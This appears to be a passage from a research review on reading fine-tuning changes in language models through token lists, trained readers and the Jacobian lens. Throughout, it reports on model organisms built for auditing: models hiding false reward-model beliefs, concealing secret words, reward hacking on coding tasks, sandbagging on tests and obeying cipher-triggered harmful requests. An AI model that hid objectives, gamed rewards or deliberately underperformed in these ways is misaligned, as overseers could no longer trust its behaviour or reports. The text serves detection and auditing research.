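Kocher and colleagues tested whether their method, Diff Mining, works better than the Activation Difference Lens on mixed training data. They used versions of the cake organism trained with zero to two web texts per synthetic document. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens, and the agent got better grades with Diff Mining's lists.

A plausible reason is that Diff Mining doesn't need one large, constant shift. A small rise in an unlikely token can still put it among the top 100 in many contexts, and these appearances add up over thousands of contexts. The method also seems sensitive enough to pick up the added data, since pornographic and vulgar tokens rose in many of the diluted models. Kocher and colleagues suggest that web text contains such language and that training on this text may partly undo the chat model's earlier suppression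 of that language.

The comparison covers only one subject in one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and it uses the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens rather than Patchscope, which had been the better decoder. Still, the results show that moderate dilution doesn't erase the trace from the model's outputs, so the older method failed on mixed data partly because its readout didn't recover the trace.

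These results are weaker evidence about ordinary post-training. Even at the highest dilution, a third of the training texts were about the same unusual way of baking cakes. A developer's instruction data covers thousands of subjects, and no single one is likely to make up close to a third of it. Minder and colleagues report that their lens detected little or no trace of chat tuning.

### Finding a third of the hidden biases

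The most demanding test of Diff Mining used a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Samuel Marks and colleagues designed the model for an auditing game, and it was later trained to hide these beliefs. Kocher and colleagues report that a single pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The most frequent token, "AI", appeared in 60.6 per cent of contexts and reflects the beliefs' shared theme.

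| Tokens found | What the model had learned to believe about reward models |
|---|---|
| Kotlin | They penalise nullable types in code written in Kotlin |
| chocolate | They favour recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| atomic, aluminum, silicon | They favour answers that give an element's atomic number |
| decimal | They favour numbers with at least one decimal place |
| math | They favour telling users that mathematics can be difficult |

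This organism partly addresses the overfitting objection, because its training covered so many subjects that none of the 52 could dominate. But the researchers matched tokens to beliefs while looking at the full list, which mentions so many programming languages and everyday subjects that some words in almost any set of 100 would match something. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are convincing matches because there is little reason for them to rise on web text, but "tech" and "math", which the researchers also count, are less convincing. Running the same matching on tokens from an unrelated fine-tune of Llama would show how many matches occur by chance.

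The results also depend on the reference text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds", which corresponds to one about how to write probabilities. Someone who didn't already suspect these beliefs would need to try many kinds of text and sort through a separate list for each.

### A topic is not a rule

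The table also shows how much a token list leaves out. "Decimal" comes close to giving the rule. "Kotlin" identifies only a programming language, not nullable types or the claim that reward models favor them. The false fact about Kansas is that voters accepted an abortion ban, which they actually rejected. Training on either version would probably raise the scores of "Kansas", "abortion" and "vote", so an auditor couldn't tell from those words whether the model had learned the true version or the false one.

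Diff Mining can also miss words that a model learns to avoid, because it counts only rising scores. Related words in the list sometimes make up for this. For a model trained to hide the word "smile", the top tokens included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis". A person might guess the hidden word from these, but only if they knew there was one.

The agent's grades follow the same pattern. With the Activation Difference Lens, the agent usually identified the topic but identified the specific claims much less often, even though it could question the models and read steered text.

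### What would settle the matter

The evidence lacks a blind test on broadly trained models whose training data is known. The instruction data for the open model Tulu 3 is public, so researchers could fine-tune the same base model on this mixture many times, each time adding one extra component, such as a set of medical questions answered according to an unusual rule. The component could range from a third of the data down to 1 per cent or less. Analysts would then receive only the token lists and try to identify each component from a long list of candidates.

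Some of the models should contain no extra component and differ only in their random seed, which would show how often analysts find a pattern that isn't there. Others should come in pairs that learn opposite rules about the same topic. The graders should score the topic and the rule separately, and compare the results with those of analysts who can only question the models.

If analysts could identify a component that made up 1 per cent of a varied mixture, the overfitting objection would be much weaker. If they could identify it only when it made up a third of the mixture, the two methods would be useful mainly for detecting narrow training. If they could identify the subject of the training but only guess which of two opposite rules it taught, auditors would need a readout that can express a whole claim, such as natural language autoencoders, which train a language model to describe activations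 in prose.

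## Can a trained model describe what fine-tuning changed?

Token lists rarely show the rule that a training set taught, so several groups have replaced the fixed vocabulary with a trained reader, a model that learns to turn weights or activations into answers or descriptions. A trained reader can express a rule in a sentence, and it isn't limited to directions close to token vectors. But it also learns what such descriptions usually look like, so it can produce a plausible one even when it has extracted no information from the weights or activations.

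### Training a model to report its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, introduced Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). They fine-tune many copies M₁, M₂, … of one base model, each with a change they have chosen. Each copy comes with a question qᵢ, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and the correct answer yᵢ. They then train a single LoRA adapter A to minimise the average over all copies of

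−log P(yᵢ | qᵢ, Mᵢ + A),

where Mᵢ + A is the copy with the adapter added. Only A changes during this training. To read a new fine-tuned model, they add A to it and ask the same question. The method never projects the weight difference onto the vocabulary. The difference affects the answer because it is part of the model that answers.

In the first experiment, the researchers made 4,760 copies of the base model, each with its own rank-1 LoRA. Each copy learned to bring up one topic, such as the NBA or quantum mechanics, but only if the prompt began with a secret code. Without the code, the training penalised any departure from the base model's predictions. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were new to it. OpenAI's o4-mini graded how close each reported topic was to the true one, from 1 to 5. In the baselines, o4-mini guessed the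 topic from the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers.

| Base model | DIT | Direct question | 20 ordinary questions | 20 questions with the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.29 | 1.17 | 2.12 | 4.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.76 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.71 | 1.08 | 1.82 | 4.72 |
| Gemma3-1B | 4.14 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 4.62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.82 | 1.12 | 1.55 | 4.62 |

In the three larger models, DIT did about as well as questioning by someone who knew the code. A GPT-5.1 agent that could put 20 queries to both the base and the fine-tuned model did worse than the 20 ordinary questions. DIT needs a lot of examples. On Qwen3-4B, an adapter trained on 72 copies scored 3.24 and one trained on 1,165 scored 4.73, with little improvement from adding more copies.

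In the second experiment, the adapter had to report a whole sentence, in this case a headline. The researchers trained each copy on 100 stories that spread the content of one headline over many sentences. The adapter scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. However, the models' ordinary output also revealed much of this content. When the researchers asked for a news story and had o4-mini summarise it, the summaries scored 3.65 and 4.11.

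### Where DIT fails

An adapter trained on one kind of change is almost no help on the other. The topic adapters scored 1.25 and 1.08 on the news models, and the news adapters scored 1.22 and 1.16 on the topic models. These scores are about the same as those from asking a direct question without an adapter.

Goel and colleagues also trained new DIT adapters to report the secret three-digit code instead of the topic, but these got none of the 100 test codes right in any of the five models. They suggest that reporting a topic only requires the model to express some version of the hidden behaviour, whereas reporting the code requires it to identify the input that would trigger that behaviour. If so, DIT may work mostly by switching the behaviour on. They do not establish whether the adapter reads weights or activations.

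The third failure was on fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B models. Adapters trained on rank-1 changes also worked on LoRA changes of up to rank 64, and their score stayed high on Gemma3-4B (4.58) when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. On Qwen3-4B, full fine-tuning lowered the score to 2.75, with 43 per cent of the answers getting the lowest grade and 31 per cent the highest. Some of the drop may come from the test models, since the fully fine-tuned Qwen models revealed their topics less readily even when the direct question included the code (1.88, compared with 3.28 for the rank-1 models).

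### A wider range of behaviours

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, addressed the first failure with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training examples, including harmful role-play, rare quirks and behaviours with triggers. They also added a round of preference training that favours accurate reports over invented ones. (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) later adopted the same general set-up.)

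An agent that could use the adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours and additional training not to confess them. The next best tool reached 53 per cent, and the best earlier tool that used the model's internals reached 44 per cent. The agent got ten guesses per model, which inflates all these figures.

A Llama 3.3 70B model with 52 learned beliefs about reward models admitted to 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs in the same kind of model, but an admission is more useful than a related word such as "math" because it describes the behaviour itself. However, the model never reported the aim that connected the behaviours, which was to get high scores from reward models.

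In another test, nine models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. With the adapter, seven of them reported the missing refusals at least once, but none mentioned the cipher. As with DIT's secret codes, the reports described the behavior but not its trigger. Projected reading weights, as in the film-review experiment, give information about the trigger instead, so the two approaches may complement each other.

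### One update with many factorisations

DIT adds the whole weight difference to the model. Projecting a LoRA update onto the vocabulary instead requires choosing which vectors to project, and the stored matrices don't determine that choice.

In the notation used so far, a LoRA update turns a stream vector x into xBA, so the columns of B read from the stream and the rows of A produce the output. (Papers that write vectors as columns swap the two roles.) For any invertible matrix G,

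BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A).

The two pairs of factors give the same fine-tuned model, but their rows can project to different words. Suppose the output has two coordinates, the first for "cake" and the second for "code". Let B be the identity matrix, let A have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let G have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Factors | Columns of the first | Rows of the second | Top token of each row |
|---|---|---|---|
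| B and A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) | cake, code |
| BG and G⁻¹A | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | cake, cake |

Both products have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Anyone who projected the second pair would conclude that the update was only about cake. At rank 1, the problem nearly disappears, because G is a single number that can only rescale the word list or reverse its order.

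Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove the ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which depends only on the product:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a read vector, each v is a write vector, and σ is the strength of the pair. To avoid computing the full product, they first factor B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where each Q has orthogonal, unit-length columns. The product is Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ, so they only need to decompose the small matrix R₁R₂ᵀ. This took 0.8 milliseconds per update, compared with 73 for the direct method. In the example, both pairs of factors now give "cake" with strength 2 and "code" with strength 1.

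Some ambiguity remains because each u and v can change sign together, which reverses the word lists, and directions with equal strengths can mix. Even a unique decomposition needn't be meaningful, since the written directions have to be at right angles to each other and the vectors for related words such as "cake" and "oven" generally aren't.

Han and colleagues turn each component into a vector, rather than projecting it onto words, and train a transformer on these vectors to predict facts about the adapter. They call the vectors tokens, but they have nothing to do with the vocabulary. For Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on school science questions, the transformer predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.32 percentage points, compared with 0.43 for GLNet, an earlier method that also allows for the ambiguity, and 0.77 for the best method that used the raw factors.

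W2T was much worse at identifying what text an adapter had trained on than at predicting the adapter's accuracy. Its AUC for identifying which emotions the training text expressed was 0.61, where guessing gives 0.5. The same method reached 0.90 on facial attributes in adapters for an image generator. The accuracy predictions may depend largely on the general size and shape of the updates, since those adapters had trained under many different settings. W2T therefore gives good reason to remove the ambiguity before projecting a LoRA update, but little evidence that the weights of language adapters reveal what text they trained on.

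### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Adam Karvonen and colleagues developed activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation. Like all the methods above, they learn from labelled examples. Researchers know the answer for each example from the text that produced the activation.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid labels by training two models together. The verbaliser, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The reconstructor, made from the early layers of another copy, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

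‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* therefore defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training. The descriptions still contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the verbaliser might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general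 theme is usually right and that claims which recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

### Twenty secret words

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave the verbaliser activation differences instead of whole activations. They used publicly released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model had 20 fine-tuned versions that hide a secret word in a guessing game.

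The verbaliser had never been trained on differences, so it was first tested on arithmetic with activations, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman". Over about 30,000 analogies, 80 to 87 per cent of its descriptions contained the right word, and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The third word might have suggested the answer by itself, but the figure was still 77 to 82 per cent for the analogies where it didn't.

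They then tested whether the autoencoders could reconstruct the fine-tuned models' activations. Compared with the original models, the share of variance explained rose by 0.08 to 0.12 for Qwen and changed little for the two Gemma models. For Llama, it fell by 0.06 to 0.10 on neutral prompts and by 0.24 to 0.39 on prompts that asked for the secret. The Qwen autoencoder was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had gone through heavy continued pretraining. This matches Wang's finding that the Coder models' weights had moved far from the base models' weights. Light fine-tuning seems to preserve coordinates well enough for these autoencoders to work, as it does for the tuned lens and sparse autoencoders.

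The main test ran each pair of models on 20 neutral prompts and sampled four descriptions of the difference at each position. The descriptions included the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models, and results were weakest for Gemma-3-12B. The most informative positions came before the user's prompt, in the markers that structure the conversation and in the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. At positions within the prompt, usually fewer than 30 per cent of the differences had at least one description that included the word.

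An activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so these early differences are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor therefore needs neither a revealing prompt nor any text generated by the fine-tuned model. The finding also fits results from the Activation Difference Lens, which are usually most informative in the first few tokens. But all 20 prompts give the same vector at each early position, so the results there were almost all or nothing. An auditor also has to know which positions to check. In a stricter test that pooled all positions for seven of the secret words, the right word appeared in only 9.2 per cent of descriptions for Qwen and 5.9 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

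The autoencoder did worse on three Qwen models that were trained on harmful advice and show emergent misalignment. The table gives average grades, out of 5, from the agent test that Minder and colleagues designed, with the black-box agent limited to five prompts.

| Training data | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
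| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The descriptions tended to open with a genre label, such as blog-style article, and mention finance or medicine only in passing. The agent took the labels for the main finding because they kept recurring. The habit of opening with a genre label probably comes from the Claude summaries, whose topic headings and short paragraphs persisted through the rest of the autoencoders' training.

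### Reading or guessing

In DIT's topic experiment, the correct topics must have come from the weights. The adapter and the question were the same for all 100 test models, so a reader that ignored the weight difference would have given the same answer for every model. A trained reader may report what it learned to expect in training, but that can't fully explain these results.

Expectation does seem to determine the answers when the signal is weak or unfamiliar. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on models that deliberately underperform on tests. It reported this behaviour in 33.0 per cent of its answers about two other models that did underperform, but also in 15.8 per cent of its answers about AuditBench models that didn't. In the secret-word experiment, the word "book" came up for 40 per cent of the differences from Qwen models that were hiding some other word, so the success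 on the model whose secret was "book" is little evidence that the method works.

A further experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues shows that training can easily produce either outcome. They trained the verbaliser on differences from six of the secret-word models, mixed with analogies, and gave it a bonus for including the right word. On seven unseen models, the Qwen verbaliser's rate of naming the right word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent, while its rate for wrong words was mostly below 2 per cent. With half the bonus, it learned to mention the concealment game at almost every position, apparently regardless of the activation. This scored nearly 100 per cent because all the validation models were concealing a word, and only a model with no secret would have exposed the problem.

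Another reason to expect false reports from autoencoders is that they rescale every activation to the same length, so a tiny, meaningless difference reaches the verbaliser as strongly as a large one. Researchers should therefore also run the reader on models fine-tuned on ordinary text, and discount any claim about the model under study that it also makes about those models.

### Trained readers and token lists

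| Method | Preparation | Output | Signs of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists | None | Single tokens | Often a jumbled list |
| DIT | Hundreds or thousands of labelled variants of the base model | Answers to the kind of question it trained on | None in the answer itself |
| W2T | A large collection of labelled LoRA adapters | Labels, scores and similarities | None in the prediction itself |
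| Natural language autoencoder | Two models trained together, for a single layer | Free descriptions | Poor reconstruction, or claims that don't recur |

DIT is cheap on small models. Training a topic variant of Qwen3-4B took 29 seconds on one H100 and cost about 1.6 cents, so all 4,660 cost around $75, not counting the training text or the adapter. Autoencoders cost more, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues had the budget for further training only for the two smallest. The Activation Difference Lens requires no training and still had the best average on the harmful-advice models.

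DIT has no such direct comparison, because Goel and colleagues tested it only against methods that question the model. Their topic models would be a hard test for token lists. Training kept the models' behaviour normal without the code, so the average activation difference on ordinary text may be small. If token lists failed on them, it would show that a weight difference can contain a nameable topic that vocabulary projection doesn't reveal. The models are public, so anyone could run this test.

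The main drawback of trained readers is that their mistakes are as fluent as their correct answers, whereas a jumbled token list is a clear sign that the projection has failed. Reconstructing the activation from the description is only a partial check, because a description can capture enough to rebuild most of an activation and still get the details wrong. The reported reconstruction scores are also for whole activations, not for differences. However, a full sentence is easier to test than a token list. For example, an auditor can test the claim that a model introduces errors when asked to fix spelling by giving it some misspelt text to correct.

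## Are chat and reasoning training readable in token space?

Most successful readings so far come from narrow fine-tuning, not from the broad training that produces assistants and reasoning models. The Activation Difference Lens found little or no trace of chat tuning, but it averages over random web text. Chat training mainly teaches a model how to respond to users, so its effects may be readable only on text where a user addresses the model.

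### Early readings of instruction tuning

Wu, Yao and colleagues made an early attempt to read instruction tuning in token space in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (2023). They found the main directions of the feed-forward weights in base and instruction-tuned models, projected them onto the vocabulary to get lists of words, and compared the concepts in those lists. They concluded that instruction tuning rotates the knowledge in the feed-forward layers towards the tasks users ask for. Like other comparisons of singular vectors, this method can exaggerate a rotation. It also projects each model's weights separately rather than projecting the difference between the two sets of weights.

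*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared next-token probabilities before and after instruction tuning. They found that most of the shifts affected stylistic tokens, such as transitional words, and that the knowledge in the answers came from the untuned model. Ren and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning connects instructions with knowledge the model already has. If both groups are right, a token list for chat training might consist largely of words such as "however", which would describe the style of the training data but not explain why the model refuses some requests.

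### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens skips the layers above the one it is applied to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) replaces those layers with a linear approximation.

A small change to the stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final stream at t and at later positions t′. The Jacobian is the d-by-d matrix of these rates of change. Its entry in row a and column b shows how fast component b of the final stream changes with component a of the intermediate stream. Gurnee and colleagues average this matrix over the positions t and t′ and over 1,000 texts that resemble pretraining data:

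J = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Each layer has its own J, and the lens computes

softmax(norm(hJ)U),

where norm is the model's final normalisation. In any single text, the Jacobian also reflects what the model is doing with a concept at that moment. Averaging keeps what the vector tends to make the model write across many contexts, either immediately or later.

A two-dimensional example shows why this helps in earlier layers. Let the unembedding vector for "danger" be (1, 0) and the middle-layer activation h be (0, 1). The logit lens gives "danger" a score of 0. Now suppose the later layers add twice the second component to the first. Then J has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), so hJ is (2, 1), and "danger" scores 2 before normalisation. If the later layers did this in only half of the sampled contexts, the score would be 1. The logit lens is the special case where J is the identity matrix,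 a reasonable approximation only near the output.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one prompt, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively deeper layers. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" until more than halfway through the model. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the final prediction, gave "red" from about 38 per cent of the way through and largely missed "Mars". The Jacobian lens recovered more of the intermediate concepts than the other lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

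The readable part of an activation is small, but Gurnee and colleagues found that it has a large effect on what a model reports. When they approximated activations with up to about 25 of the lens's token directions, these directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance. In one experiment, the model was asked to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a readable part, with 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder, then used each part at equal strength to swap in a different item. The readable part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

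### Reactions while the user is still speaking

Gurnee and colleagues then compared one of Anthropic's production chat models with its base model. They gave both models the same prompts and got similar answers, so the comparison is about what happens in the models before they answer.

In the first example, a user mentions taking Tylenol and says "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is normal, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. At the word "is", before the user has asked for anything, the chat model's top tokens included "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose. The base model's tokens included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

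The researchers also built three small sets of prompts and chose in advance what to look for in each.

| User's message | Prompts | Tokens of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A practical question that mentions a recent death | 9 | sorry, loss, grief, sympathy |
| An innocent account of something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator | 10 | danger, unsafe, warning, toxic |
| A request to think of an item and not reveal it yet | 7 | The answer the model later gives |

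At each position, they took the median rank of these tokens across the middle layers, then recorded the best rank reached during each of the user's message and the answer. In both models, the tokens ranked at or near the top during the answer. In the chat model, they also did so during the user's message, but in the base model they typically did not.

The high ranks during the answer are a useful control because they show the lens can also find these concepts in the base model. The Tylenol example is convincing because its two versions differ only in the dose. However, the sets are tiny, and the researchers chose the tokens. They tested whether expected reactions appear earlier after training, so the results don't show whether someone who knew nothing about the training could discover it from the lists.

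Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a base model needs its activations on the user's text to predict the user's next word. A chat model no longer has to predict that word, so it can use the same positions to prepare the Assistant's response. This would help explain why the Activation Difference Lens found so little on random web pages, since few of them describe an overdose.

The result fits the view that fine-tuning redirects existing computations, because the base model can produce the same sympathy and warnings but represents them later. The change is also readable in words, so this view doesn't conflict here with the view that fine-tuning makes word-like changes. Some of the words also match features that crosscoders found in chat models, such as features that respond to harmful requests.

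### Reactions to the model's own output

Three further experiments tested for signs that the chat model monitors itself. In the first, the model played one of 40 characters, such as a demon or a poet, or continued one of 12 conversations in which the Assistant had drifted out of character. At the start of the Assistant's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the chat model. These words didn't rank highly when the system prompt identified the model as Claude, and they never did in the base model.

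In the second, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, committing it to the option it had rejected. Right after this, "BUT" appeared strongly in the chat model's readout, much more than in the base model's or after a factual error. The objection rarely appeared in the output, and in 88 per cent of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected.

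The third experiment told the models not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while they copied out an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept appeared in both models' readouts in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 per cent of the chat model's trials and 17 per cent of the base model's, and "damn" appeared in 82 and 30 per cent. Neither appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model assessing its own thinking, but they acknowledge that the prohibition itself might produce these words, whether or not the model complies.

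### Following a model through reinforcement learning

The same paper applies the lens to a model organism that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks. They first trained it on synthetic documents that described ways to cheat, then applied reinforcement learning on coding tasks and finally safety training. Gurnee and colleagues compared the checkpoints from these stages with a clean version on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They started each answer with the word "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" ranked among the top ten.

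The clean model's readouts contained almost none of these words. The words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made them more frequent, and safety training reduced them somewhat. On prompts unrelated to coding, the readouts showed no signal at any stage.

So reinforcement learning can change a readout in a way people understand, but this case is easier than ordinary reasoning training because the documents had already taught the model about cheating and the researchers knew which words to count. An ordinary reasoning model may improve at mathematics without developing any theme that a few words could capture.

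Gurnee and colleagues also tested Samuel Marks's auditing-game model, which had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the prompt was a simple multiplication problem. They never appeared in the readouts of a version without the hidden objective, and the logit lens didn't reveal them. The two words suggest the theme of the training but not the individual biases.

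### Where the Jacobian lens fails

Like other vocabulary projections, the lens can only give single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection". Its list of tokens also doesn't show how the concepts are related. If the list contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can guess the connection, but the model may represent more structure than the list shows.

Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are noisy and mostly meaningless. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers contain nothing that could be put into words or whether the lens just can't read them. Even in later layers, some readouts make no sense. A change that fine-tuning makes in the early layers may therefore become visible only after later layers have processed it.

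They also gave the lens to an automated auditor to assess 18 claims about six conversations. On four of the conversations, this auditor did about as well as one with a natural language autoencoder. On the other two, it scored 4.5 and 6.0 out of 10, while the auditor with the autoencoder scored 10.0 and 9.9. In one of these, the auditor had to determine whether the model had noticed that its answer earned a hidden reward. The lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the auditor considered too vague. The comparison favours the autoencoder, though, because the researchers had used autoencoders to establish the correct answers.

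### One lens on four versions of OLMo-3

Anthropic doesn't release its base models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the same pair. The open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct allows a similar test because its developers published checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and the final stage of reinforcement learning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied how these checkpoints add numbers.

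In addition, the digit carried from one column to the next is an intermediate result. Linear probes recovered the incoming carry with similar accuracy after SFT (71 per cent at the end of the prompt) and after reinforcement learning (74 per cent). Always guessing the more common value gives 57 per cent. The main change was in the written reasoning. When Dalton tested the SFT model on 100 problems, it answered 89 per cent correctly when given its own reasoning and 96 per cent when given the final model's. The final model answered 91 per cent correctly with the SFT model's reasoning and 95 per cent with its own.

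Dalton applied a Jacobian lens fitted on the OLMo-3 base model, unchanged, to the base, SFT, DPO and final models. The test covered three layers and 30 steps in which a written solution uses a carry, such as "8 + 1 (carry) = 9". The lens readouts changed most in the last of the three layers, at the position immediately before the carry value. They changed much more between SFT and DPO than between DPO and the final model. The last stage made the written reasoning more useful but hardly changed the readouts at these steps.

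The lens also needs an output layer to turn its vectors into token scores. Dalton used the final normalisation and unembedding matrix of either the base model or the checkpoint under study. The table gives the median rank (1 is best) of the correct next token at the latest layer.

| Position | Output layer | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the carry value | Checkpoint's own | 1,136 | 33,643 | 49,591 |
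| Before the carry value | Base model's | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Before the result | Checkpoint's own | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Before the result | Base model's | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This comes close to a direct test of whether two models share tokens, because the same vector passes through both models' output layers. The output layers largely agree about the result but disagree completely about the carry. The base-fitted lens may produce vectors unlike those the later models' output layers were trained on, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the token tables have changed much in general. But it does show that good results at one position don't guarantee good results a few tokens earlier. Dalton used the base model's output layer to compare checkpoints, because using each checkpoint's own output layer might lead a researcher to conclude that training had erased the carry.

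Even with the better output layer, the readouts need careful interpretation. In one example from the final model, the five most probable tokens before the carry value were all variants of the word "carry", and the correct digit ranked 82nd. Before the result of "6 + 8 + 1", all four models' readouts ranked 14, the subtotal without the carry, above 15, although the written solution continued with 15.

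Dalton warns that the readouts are not evidence that a model uses the information they show. In other experiments, moving activations along the probe's carry direction didn't make the models calculate with a different carry. Dalton also copied activations from a problem with the opposite carry, and none of the 64 attempts produced the complete answer that the new carry should have given. The 30 steps are also not typical, since Dalton chose steps that had a large influence on the rest of the solution. Gurnee and colleagues test causation with a different method, counterfactual reflection training, which changes what a model would say if asked to reflect.

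### Reasoning in one direction per matrix

Another approach is to make the weight change from reasoning training small enough to inspect. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. They trained a rank-1 LoRA on all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of the 64 layers. The adapter has less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the model, but it achieved most of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

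| Benchmark | Before | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

At rank 1, each change has one activation per token, so the whole adapter produces 448 activations at each position. For each activation, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages where it was largest and used GPT-5-mini to describe what they had in common. GPT-5-mini classified 22 per cent of the directions as having one clear meaning, about the same rate as for ordinary feed-forward neurons. The adapter's directions responded more often than those neurons to answers, instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases that organise an argument.

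A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 numbers produced about 2,000 features, 62 per cent of which had a clear meaning. Some correspond closely to words, such as one for "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation. Another responds to "is" only where it expresses equality in a mathematical definition, a condition that a vector's top tokens wouldn't reveal even if they included "is".

Removing the adapter's feed-forward parts did far more damage than removing its attention parts. Changes to the gate matrix, which helps determine how strongly each neuron fires, had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. This resembles the film-review experiment, where the recognisable changes were all in reading weights. It suggests that much of the training changed when existing neurons fire rather than what they write.

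Ward and colleagues interpreted the adapter through texts, so their results don't show whether it is readable in token space. This would be easy to test. Each of the seven matrices either reads from the residual stream or writes to it, so each rank-1 change has exactly one vector of the stream's length. We could project the resulting 320 reading vectors and 128 writing vectors into token space. If the direction that responds to "Wait" projects to "Wait", while the more abstract ones project to jumbled lists of tokens, we would have a rough estimate of how much of the adapter is word-like.

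The adapter also doesn't show what reinforcement learning does, because Ward and colleagues trained it with supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning. Their steering results were inconclusive. The directions had little noticeable effect until the researchers amplified them to more than 50 times their normal strength, and then the model backtracked constantly.

### Is a small change easier to read?

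Ward's adapter is easy to inspect because the researchers allowed each matrix only one new direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes only about 5 to 30 per cent of a model's parameters, but these changes have almost full rank, which means they span nearly as many directions as the matrices allow.

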